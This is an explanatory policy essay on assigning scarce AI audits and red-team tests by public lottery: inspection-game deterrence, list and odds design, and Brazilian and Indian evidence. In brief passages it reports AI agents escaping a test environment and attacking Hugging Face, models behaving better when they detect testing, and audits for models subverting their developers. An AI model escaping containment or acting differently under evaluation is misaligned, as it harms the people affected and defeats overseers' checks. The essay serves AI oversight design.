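# Allocating scarce AI audits and red-team tests by lottery: how to design the draw and when it can be trusted

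## Why audits of AI developers are scarce and who allocates them now

An audit lottery is a random draw, usually held in public, that decides whom a limited number of auditors will examine. Brazil has used one to choose which municipalities its federal auditors visit, and many courts assign cases to judges by lot. A lottery could also decide which AI developers (companies that train AI models) face an outside audit, who carries it out, and when. A draw takes these choices away from officials who might sell them, but the people who run the draw or carry out the audit may also be corrupt.

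As of December 2026, no AI regime appears to allocate audits by lottery. Developers mostly pick the organisations that examine them and negotiate the terms in private.

### What an audit and a red-team test consist of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike ordinary testing, an audit relies on non-public information, including the model's internals, the training process, governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. The paper recommends that audits cover misuse (such as using a model for a cyberattack), unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It also recommends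 that they cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer.

A red-team test is narrower than an audit. AFP describes red-teaming as deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave to expose flaws. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), testers typically write questions or scenarios, run the model through them and study the results. They might check whether a model will help with hacking, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from such tests about any setting other than the one tested. Evaluators also worry that models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

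An assessment that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 calls for both red-teaming and auditing. The blogger thezvi reproduces the plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Red-teaming provides direct evidence on the second claim. To judge what training encouraged or what models did during internal use, Apollo needs training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

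Audits also differ in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at the top level could an evaluator rule out material deception by the developer, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A developer determined to deceive its evaluators could therefore probably pass an audit today, whether the audit was assigned by lottery or some other method.

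### Why there are so few slots

A slot is one audit or red-team test that the available evaluators can carry out in a given period. The number of slots depends first on staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, including Apollo, Transluce and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the group struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

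The teams that enter a company are tiny. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigation consisted of two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit, who had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. AI labour may well let a team cover more in each audit slot in future, but in this case it also made the analysis weaker.

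Money is less of a constraint than it was, at least for the best-known evaluators. METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. A much larger sum is expected from Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, or about $400 million a year between them if spread evenly. That money should eventually increase the supply of trained evaluators, but for now where it goes depends on a developer's choice of partner. Anthropic itself says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

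Access also takes money and staff time from both sides. Anthropic gave METR's researchers laptops, office space and internal tools, and encouraged its own staff to spend time talking to them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Heavy testing uses a lot of computing power, some of which METR gets free from the companies it examines. A developer that lets outsiders see its model architecture or its customers' data takes a commercial and a security risk, so it admits few of them, usually under a contract written for the occasion. Negotiating each contract takes time away from testing.

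The fourth limit is the speed of releases. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before it goes public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model, narrowed its work to fit, and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, the time often necessary for an independent evaluation is 20 business days or more. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

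Demand for audits, meanwhile, has jumped. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In less than three weeks of September 2026, the largest American developers all promised to bring in outside evaluators, and they would largely be relying on the same few people.

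### Who allocates the slots in late 2026

Allocating audits involves separate choices about which developer is audited, which evaluator does the audit, and when it happens or what it covers. The developer now usually has the main say in all of these choices. It volunteers, approaches an evaluator, and negotiates the dates and scope. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

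The most ambitious arrangements place evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this in a September 12, 2026 essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18. Anthropic added six METR researchers on October 15 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It now sorts its evaluators into three tiers by how much they may see and publish, and only METR is in the top tier so far.

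OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a second assessment of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the access is narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the team. The evaluators are serious, but OpenAI chose them and decided what each would examine and for how long.

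OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way of keeping a promise made at the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Its main steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, are internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) also lists an internal team to check the controls, and notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A developer could therefore satisfy it with any evaluator it likes. The accord also has no legal weight, according to Eastland's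 *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026).

The US government has also been preparing its own voluntary review of models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for it. If the framework contains a rule for choosing which models to examine more closely, the public cannot check whether reviewers follow it.

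California has gone furthest in law, but it regulates evaluators and leaves most developers free to do without them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up the framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Despite that headline, the two laws do not require any developer to undergo an audit, although having one can reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the laws must register,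 and an evaluator may also seek a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organization". An executive order of September 18 moved some deadlines up by about a year. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

California requires outside audits in one area of AI, companion chatbots. Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, requires their operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

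The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make audits compulsory but would not change who chooses the evaluator. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

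The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would set audit requirements by developer size. Developers in both of its size categories must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer must also, over the past 36 months, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with its own published safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months. The federal government would license the verifiers, but each developer would hire its own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office adds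 that states could no longer impose new requirements of their own on outside audits for catastrophic risk.

Two provisions suggest that the drafters expected the shortage. The duty to retain a verifier would begin only once the government has licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", and Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand. A lottery would fit most naturally into a third provision, which would let the responsible Commerce Department official order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding. The bill gives grounds for such an order but no method for choosing among several developers that meet them.

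None of these arrangements, in force or proposed, provides for a lot at any point.

### Ten developers, four slots

An invented example illustrates the possible uses of a draw. The draw selects from a fixed list of ten developers, of which A, B and C are very large and D to J are smaller. Five evaluator teams can together fill four slots every six months. Each team takes at most one slot per round, so one team is always free to step in if another has a conflict of interest.

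If all ten companies count as at least "large" under the FRONTIER Act and every required report uses one slot, the annual compliance audits would need ten slots and the six-monthly reports on A, B and C would need another six. That is sixteen slots a year, but the teams have only eight, so a person or a procedure has to decide which companies go without.

The most obvious use of a draw is to choose which developers to audit. Four developers can be drawn from ten in 210 different combinations. If all are equally likely, each developer's odds (its probability of selection in one draw) are 40%. The same draw would miss A, B and C one time in six, since 35 of the 210 combinations contain only smaller companies. A draw prevents an official who used to decide whom to inspect from sparing a friend, though the friend may still escape inspection by chance.

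Matching evaluators to developers is a separate step from choosing which developers to audit. Once the four developers are known, there are 120 ways to assign each of them a different one of the five teams. Drawing the assignment at random stops a developer from hiring a team it expects to be lenient. This would work even if a law required every developer to be audited, which would remove the need for a lottery to choose among them.

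A draw can also decide the timing or subject of an audit. It might pick the week the team arrives at developer B, or which of B's models or safety claims the team examines. B then knows an audit is coming but cannot prepare only the part it expects the evaluators to look at. A regime could leave one of these decisions to chance and let people make the others, but a corrupt organiser needs to control only one decision that matters.

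People who ask for a "fair" draw often want several different things from it. A draw is fair if every developer's real chance of selection matches the published odds, and if those odds rest on reasons that apply to all developers alike. Fair odds can be unequal, since there may be good reasons to examine some developers more often than others. A draw is credible if the person running it cannot break the procedure to their advantage without getting caught. It is trusted if the developers, the evaluators and the public believe the result.

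A draw can be fair, credible or trusted without being the other two. If an honest clerk pulls four names from a hat in a locked office, the draw is fair but not credible, because a clerk bribed by developer A could produce an equally plausible list. If an organiser publishes a rule that gives A odds of one in a thousand for no stated reason, and then follows it where everyone can check, the draw is credible but unfair. A televised draw from a glass bowl might be widely trusted even if the slips are marked. A mathematically sound draw might not be trusted by a company whose managers cannot follow the proof and whose name has just come up for the third time in a row.

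## Deciding whether to use a lottery at all

Instead of holding a lottery, an official with eight audit slots a year and ten developers could try to audit everyone, take the companies in a fixed order, rank them by risk, rely on judgement, or wait for volunteers. A lottery is worth the trouble only if it works better than these methods, and a corrupt official would abuse each of them differently.

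### Five other ways to choose

Auditing every developer leaves the official no exemptions to sell. But eight slots are not enough for ten full audits, so some audits must be smaller, and the official still decides which. A bribed official could send developer A two junior testers for a week and record that as its audit.

A fixed rotation is nearly as hard to corrupt as a lottery, because anyone can compare the published order with the actual visits. With four slots every six months, each of the ten developers would be visited once every 15 months. But developers would also know when their turn was coming, so they could clean up before it and relax afterwards. An official could still favour a friend when writing the initial order, or later by swapping two names and citing scheduling reasons.

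Ranking by risk sends evaluators where a failure would do the most harm. A formula limits the official's freedom, but somebody still has to choose its factors and their weights. If there are four slots, whoever sets the weights can exempt a friend entirely with a small change that moves the friend from fourth place to fifth. Developers can also game the formula, for instance by keeping a training run just below a computing threshold. In *Taming Chance*, a pair of lectures on decisions by lot, Elster (1987) warns that any criterion people can manipulate encourages them to waste effort on manipulating it.

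Letting officials choose which companies to audit is the most flexible method, since they can act on a tip from a worried employee the day it arrives. It is also the most open to bribery. An official who spares one company can always find some reason to audit another instead, and outsiders have little chance of telling whether the real reason was a bribe.

AI audits are mostly voluntary now. Developers who volunteer are more likely to cooperate, which matters a lot when evaluators depend on the company for access. But a developer with something to hide can decline, or arrange a narrow audit with a friendly evaluator, which a corrupt official can then accept as sufficient.

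Elster argues that a draw made on the spot can work better than either discretion or a predetermined rule. In his jury example, a prosecution that picks the jurors will pick sympathetic ones, while an impartial but predictable rule gives the defendant time to bribe the jurors. Choosing jurors by a late draw prevents both problems. It also removes much of the reason to bribe or threaten the official who would otherwise have chosen, provided that the official cannot steer the draw.

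### Keeping reasons out

Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, calls the central property of a lottery its "sanitizing effect". A decision by lot uses no reasons, so neither bad nor good reasons can influence it. People usually defend lotteries on grounds of indeterminacy (no option is clearly best), fairness or incentives, and Stone holds that all three defences reduce to this effect. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, gives the resulting test, which is to use a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

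The book distinguishes two situations, which Adrian Vermeule's 2012 review describes as tiebreaking and precaution. Tiebreaking applies when the official has no good reason to choose one candidate over another. If the official knows nothing that separates developers D to J, drawing among them loses nothing. Elster would extend this to cases where differences exist but are not worth the resources needed to find them. Precaution applies when good reasons exist but nobody trusts the official to act on them. Developer A may well deserve an audit more than D, and using a lottery means setting that aside to stop A from buying its way out. Vermeule notes that how often this trade is worth making depends on the facts of the case.

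Vermeule thinks Stone missed one situation. When people cannot agree on what counts as a good reason, they may all accept a lottery as their second choice. This seems likely to happen with AI. One legislator may want the most capable models audited first, another the companies with the weakest security, and a third the chatbots that children use.

### Equal claims

The philosopher John Broome's argument for lotteries does not depend on distrusting anyone. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice, and Piller reconstructs his answer in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome uses "claims" for reasons to give a person a good that are duties owed to that person, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, handing it to one of them treats them unequally. A lottery is fairer because it at least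 gives them the same chance, though one patient still ends up with nothing. Giving the kidney to neither would be perfectly fair, but the benefit of saving a life normally outweighs the unfairness.

An audit is mostly a burden, so developers have a claim to be spared it, and those that pose similar risks have equal claims. On Broome's view, the fairest options would then be to audit all of them or none. Auditing none is no use to the public, so if there are too few slots to audit all, a lottery is the best remaining option. The developer that is drawn still has a complaint. Piller notes that two competing firms may each prefer that neither of them get a public resource rather than have the other win it by lottery. A developer that spends two months hosting evaluators while its rival trains a new model might feel similarly.

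The argument from claims is weaker for AI developers than for patients. Developers often pose very different risks, so their claims to be spared are not equal. The people a dangerous model might harm also have more at stake than any company on the list.

### Keeping developers guessing

The inspection game is a standard two-player model of why inspectors should be unpredictable. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a simple version. The numbers used here are invented. A developer gains 2 by skipping a safety measure but incurs a penalty of 5 if inspected. Skipping the measure therefore earns the developer 2 without an inspection and −3 with one, while complying earns 0. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a violation adds 5.

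Neither player can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always comes, the developer complies, which makes the inspections a waste of effort. If the inspector then stops coming, the developer cheats, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. The only equilibrium has both of them acting at random:

- If the inspector comes with probability *y*, cheating earns 2 − 5*y* on average. This equals the payoff from complying when *y* = 2/5, or 40%.
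- If the developer cheats with probability *x*, inspecting earns 5*x* − 1 on average. This equals the payoff from staying away when *x* = 1/5, or 20%.

In general, the inspection rate is the developer's gain divided by the penalty, and the cheating rate is the cost of inspecting divided by the inspector's reward, so the cheating rate doesn't depend on the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 10 halves the inspection rate to 20% but leaves cheating at 20%, because the inspector responds by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the model to an AI system and the auditor that checks its work, calls this the "paradox of penalties".

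Bribery increases cheating under the same formula. Suppose the developer pays the inspector 1.5 for every period without a visit. Inspecting then costs the inspector 2.5 in total, including the lost bribe, and equilibrium cheating rises from 20% to 50%.

A public draw with fixed odds prevents the inspector from responding to a tougher penalty by inspecting less often. Drawing four developers from ten gives each the 40% odds in the example. At those odds, any penalty above 5 gives cheating a negative average payoff, and a penalty of 10 makes that payoff −2. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for a limited number of inspections spread over a larger number of periods: if the inspector can commit to the random strategy, the inspected party obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. Because developers can count inspections, an organiser should put audited developers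 back on the list for the next draw, so that none can work out that they are safe.

The model assumes that every inspection catches the violation and that there is a real penalty. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating, inspection does not deter cheating even when it is certain to happen. Under the White House accord, which has no penalties, any deterrence would have to come from bad publicity or lost customers.

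Developers also have to believe that the audits will happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that sees no audit and cannot tell whether the inspector chose not to audit or lacked the capacity to. Each missed audit makes the firm more likely to suspect a lack of capacity, and deterrence can collapse even though the inspector's capacity has not changed. A public draw could help, because developers would know which audits to expect and could see them take place. It would also make any missed audits obvious.

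### What a random sample can establish

An official who checks only suspicious cases learns little about everyone else, a bias that random sampling avoids. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using random sampling inside AI companies. Outside auditors would question researchers about work they are responsible for, much of it written by AI, to check that at least one human understands each important part. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work.

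The auditors would choose many of the cases themselves, looking for important work or signs of careless review. Bodkin and colleagues also want a portion chosen at random, either overall or within each part of the organisation, so that results can show trends. Auditors may normally decide that a piece of work needs no audit after reading up on it, but not if it was selected at random. This rule is sensible because the sample would no longer be random if auditors could drop cases after looking at them.

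If a fraction *f* of the work would fail an audit, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, reaching a 99% chance takes 90 audits, and the proposal recommends relying on warning signs when failures are that rare.

These numbers depend on having an enormous amount of a large developer's work to sample from, so they do not carry over to a draw among developers. If three of ten developers were faulty, a draw of four would miss all three one time in six, the same chance it has of missing A, B and C. If exactly one of the four drawn is faulty, the total among the ten could be anything from one to seven. Brazil can estimate how common corruption is by drawing from thousands of municipalities, but a sample of four AI companies is too small for much statistical estimation.

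### What a lottery throws away

The best evidence against random selection comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, an outline by the research network J-PAL, describes an experiment that researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 960 high-polluting plants in three districts. They randomly assigned 481 plants to receive more inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter and had a 0.66 probability of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. The regulator could not choose which plants got the added inspections.

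*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra random inspections roughly doubled the inspection rate but raised compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

The experiment had changed both the number of inspections and who chose the plants, so the researchers built a model to separate the two effects. They found that the regulator targeted its inspections aggressively. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model's simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

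That ratio roughly indicates how much corruption it takes to justify a lottery. Suppose an honest choice is worth three times a random one and a sold choice is worth nothing. Discretion then does better than a lottery until the official has sold more than two thirds of the slots. The true threshold could be lower, because the worst offenders have the most to gain from buying an exemption, and sparing just a few of them would destroy much of the value of targeting.

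The threefold figure may not apply directly to AI, because it comes from a simulation that assumes a regulator is trying to cut pollution as much as it can. The random inspections confirm that Gujarat's regulator knew something useful, but they cannot show how a regulator paid by the dirtiest plants would have behaved. A new AI regulator would also have far less experience of its companies. Much of what it did know, such as which developers are largest and which have had serious incidents, would be public. An organiser can use public facts to set unequal odds, so a lottery would lose only what the official knows but cannot or will not publish, such as a confidential tip.

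### Why not audit all ten?

The Gujarat experiment alone included 960 plants, but there are so few leading AI developers that it seems strange to leave any of them out by chance. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give this objection some support in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where potential harm was severe and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, they leave the evidence to private auditors and check only the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that if AI remains risky and the developers few, governments may need to do more of the auditing directly, perhaps with hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.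 Their findings describe what governments do, since they did not measure which regimes worked best.

The objection is correct for the largest developers. If a model could cause a catastrophe, saving one slot is a poor reason to leave its developer unexamined for a year. A lottery among these companies makes sense only as a temporary measure while governments and evaluators hire more staff.

A common reply is to give every developer a minimum audit and use the draw to assign deeper ones. In the ten-developer example, half a slot each would take five of the year's eight slots. The remaining three could go to deeper audits of three developers drawn at random, giving each a 30% chance of being chosen. But half a slot may not be enough for a real audit. Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level requires deep access over a period of months. A shorter visit could leave evaluators relying on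 the company's own claims, and ten such visits might reassure the public more than they should. Gujarat's experiment also combined a guaranteed inspection with random extra ones, and it barely improved compliance.

Drawing the *topic* of an audit by lot is more promising, because it takes up no audit slots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control checked. With a fresh draw each time, the chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. If the auditor checked the same eight controls every year, the average across all 20 would still be 32% per audit, but the company would soon learn which 12 it could safely neglect. A fresh draw prevents this. The source recommends aiming checks where faults are likely and using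 cheap automated tests that spot more of them, but an auditor could do both and still draw some of the topics by lot.

Random timing works in a similar way. Elster gives the example of elections, where a government that knows the date can time its economic policies to suit it. A developer that knows the week of its audit can likewise schedule its safety staff around it. But surprise audits are harder to arrange, since evaluators need accounts, computing power and people to interview, and Elster warns that uncertainty can discourage useful planning as well as scheming.

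### When to draw lots

A lottery is the better way to choose *which* developers to audit when there are too few slots and the candidates look much alike on the public evidence. It is also better when officials are so exposed to bribes or pressure that their private knowledge does more harm than good, though the Gujarat figures suggest setting a high bar for this. To deter developers, the draw must also recur, so that escaping once brings no lasting safety, and developers must expect to lose more from a finding than they gained.

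In the ten-developer example, these conditions favour a mixed arrangement. A, B and C are very large, so a published rule could give each of them one full audit a year, leaving five slots. Four of those could go by lot to the seven smaller developers, giving each a 57% chance. An official could assign the last slot to a developer named in a tip, but would have to publish the reasons later. A draw could also decide part of the topic and the week of arrival for all eight audits. Under this arrangement, a corrupt official could sell only one of the eight slots.

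## Setting the list of developers and their odds

Before the draw, someone has to decide which developers are on the list and what odds each has of being picked. An official who cannot rig the draw can still help a friend's company at this stage by leaving it off the list or moving it to a group with lower odds. People watching the draw would not notice, because the draw itself would be run honestly.

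Brazil's experience with these choices dates from 2003, when its Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, began picking municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had used federal money.

### Deciding who is on the list

For AI developers, the natural starting point is a threshold such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ computing operations, but any threshold leaves someone out. Brazil's audit lottery left out the biggest cities. Its early draws covered municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, which made up about 92% of municipalities but only 73% of the population (Ferraz and Finan, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, 2008). Most of the excluded municipalities were state capitals and coastal cities. The CGU audits capitals and larger cities in other ways, according to Prata's *A CGU vem aí!* (2020), so being off the list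 did not mean escaping scrutiny. The public can check that excluded developers are still audited only if the organiser publishes who is off the list, why, and who will audit them instead.

A dishonest organiser could define which developers enter the lottery in a way that leaves out a friend's company. For example, a rule covering companies that "sell access to" a powerful model would miss a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use.

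Developers can also restructure to lower their odds of an audit. Suppose the organiser reserves two of the four slots for the very large developers A, B and C, and two for the seven smaller ones. A then splits into two companies, each with revenue below the $5 billion threshold for "very large". The smaller group now has nine names for two slots, so the half of A that trains its most dangerous model has odds of 2 in 9, or 22%, instead of 67%. The chance that evaluators visit at least one half is 42%. B and C are now the only developers in their group, so both are certain to be audited in every draw.

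Padding the list, by contrast, lowers everyone's odds. Adding five dormant start-ups to the original ten names would cut each developer's odds in an equal draw from 40% to 27%.

A regulator could defeat most splits by listing corporate groups instead of legal entities and adding up revenue and computing power across everything under the same control. A period for objections would also help, because B and C probably know A's structure better than the regulator does and would gain from correcting A's entry. Brazil hardly needed such rules, since the law determines which municipalities exist and a mayor cannot create another one before a draw.

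### Freezing the list

The rules for a Brazilian draw of 70 municipalities, CGU's *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016), show how much an organiser has to settle in advance. The CGU published the number of places for each state, the eligible municipalities in a fixed order, and the 74 municipalities exempt after recent audits. Software then generated one random number per municipality, in list order, from a seed based on national lottery results. In each state, the municipalities with the lowest numbers got the audits. Alphabetical order would break a tie.

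The organiser of an AI draw would have to publish the final order of the list, the groups and the number of slots in each group before anyone could know the seed. In a draw of municipalities, for example, anyone who could reorder the list after learning the seed could give the low numbers to whichever municipalities they liked, while the software still produced the correct numbers.

Once the list and odds are set, no one should correct them. Otherwise an official who disliked the result could always find something to correct, such as a wrong revenue figure or a merger that had just closed. A developer that crosses the threshold a day later waits for the next draw. One that goes bankrupt in the meantime keeps its place, and if it is selected, its slot passes to the developer with the next lowest number in its group.

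The number of slots needs the same protection. If the organiser can cut four slots to three after the draw, the developer drawn fourth escapes scrutiny. In Brazil, the number was at least fixed before each lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, note that the CGU announced each state's number only right before the draw, and that it held as many as seven lotteries in some years and one in others, depending on the federal budget. A government that wants fewer audits can therefore fund fewer draws without changing the list.

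### How high the odds must be

Unlike inspections in the simple inspection game, real audits miss things, so the condition for deterrence needs another factor. A developer that cares only about money will avoid a fault if

odds × chance that an audit finds the fault × penalty > gain from the fault.

If a developer has a 0.4 chance of being drawn and evaluators then have a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation, they catch a guilty developer in one round out of five, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it. If skipping some safety tests lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $20 million, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

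Because the factors multiply, better audits can substitute for more audits. Raising the detection chance from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required penalty to about 3.1 times the gain. To get the same reduction through the odds alone, they would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.64, which takes more than six slots per round instead of four. Halving each slot to visit eight developers does not lower the required penalty if the shorter audits are half as likely to find the fault.

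A fault that persists is easier to deter, since each new draw is another chance to find it. Over four rounds, the chance of catching it rises to 59%, so a penalty of 1.7 times the gain would be enough to deter it. This holds only if the developer gains once and the penalty still applies two years later. If the developer profits from the fault again every half-year, the original condition applies in each round.

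The condition covers only faults that the developer knows about and profits from. An engineer who makes an honest mistake is not weighing the odds of an audit, so raising them will not prevent the mistake, though an audit may find it. This is consistent with evidence from Brazil, where past audits reduced corruption but Avis and colleagues found no effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork or poorly stored medical equipment.

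### Equal odds or grouped odds

With four slots per half-year, the simplest rule gives all ten developers the same odds, 4 in 10. The alternative is to group them by risk and draw within each group, with two slots for A to C and two for D to J. The penalties below assume a detection chance of 0.5.

| Rule | Odds per draw | Penalty needed to deter | Chance of escaping four draws in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
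| Equal odds, all ten developers | 4 in 10 | more than 5 times the gain | 0.13 |
| Grouped odds, A to C | 2 in 3 | more than 3 times the gain | 0.01 |
| Grouped odds, D to J | 2 in 7 | more than 7 times the gain | 0.26 |

Grouping also guarantees that every draw includes two of the very large developers, which an equal draw does not. However, the seven smaller developers get less attention. Each has about a one in four chance of going two years without an audit, so on average nearly two of them would. This trade-off is reasonable if the largest models are the most dangerous, but bad if the smaller companies have the weakest safeguards. In that case, the lower odds of an audit would also encourage those companies to neglect their safeguards further.

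With two-thirds odds in each draw, each very large developer still has a one in nine chance of not being picked in either of the year's two draws. If that seems too high, the organiser can instead guarantee A, B and C an audit every year.

The facts that justify grouping also make it easy to abuse. An official who moves C to the group of smaller developers cuts its odds from 67% to 25%, because that group then has eight names for two slots. The boundary should therefore depend on figures that outsiders can check, and the organiser should fix it before knowing which companies will fall near it.

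An organiser could use weights instead of groups, for instance by putting three tickets in the drum for each of A, B and C and one for each of the others. If a developer's remaining tickets are removed once it wins a slot, A, B and C each have odds of about 66% and the others about 29%, almost the same as with grouping. But weighting doesn't guarantee that any of the largest three will be selected, and in about 2% of draws none of them is. The ticket counts are also misleading, because three times as many tickets gives only about 2.3 times the odds. An organiser who uses weights should publish the resulting odds alongside the ticket counts.

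The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses weighted random selection to decide which civilian chemical plants to inspect. For plants that produce large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, the Convention's Verification Annex lists three weighting factors: a fair spread of inspections across regions, what the organisation's staff know about each plant and its activities, and proposals from member states. The Convention left member states to agree later on the basis for these proposals.

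The annex also caps the number of inspections, and the caps can matter more than the weights. No plant in this category receives more than two a year. A country receives at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared in this and a related category, up to 20. A country with 20 plants can receive four inspections, or one for every five plants, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one for every 50. Countries had diplomatic reasons to accept such limits. A similar cap on AI audits per country would mostly protect the United States and China, where the most capable developers are.

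### Whether an audited developer stays in the draw

A developer excused from the next draw because it has just hosted evaluators has no chance of being selected for half a year. The exemption seems fair, but during that time no penalty is large enough to deter the developer from anything.

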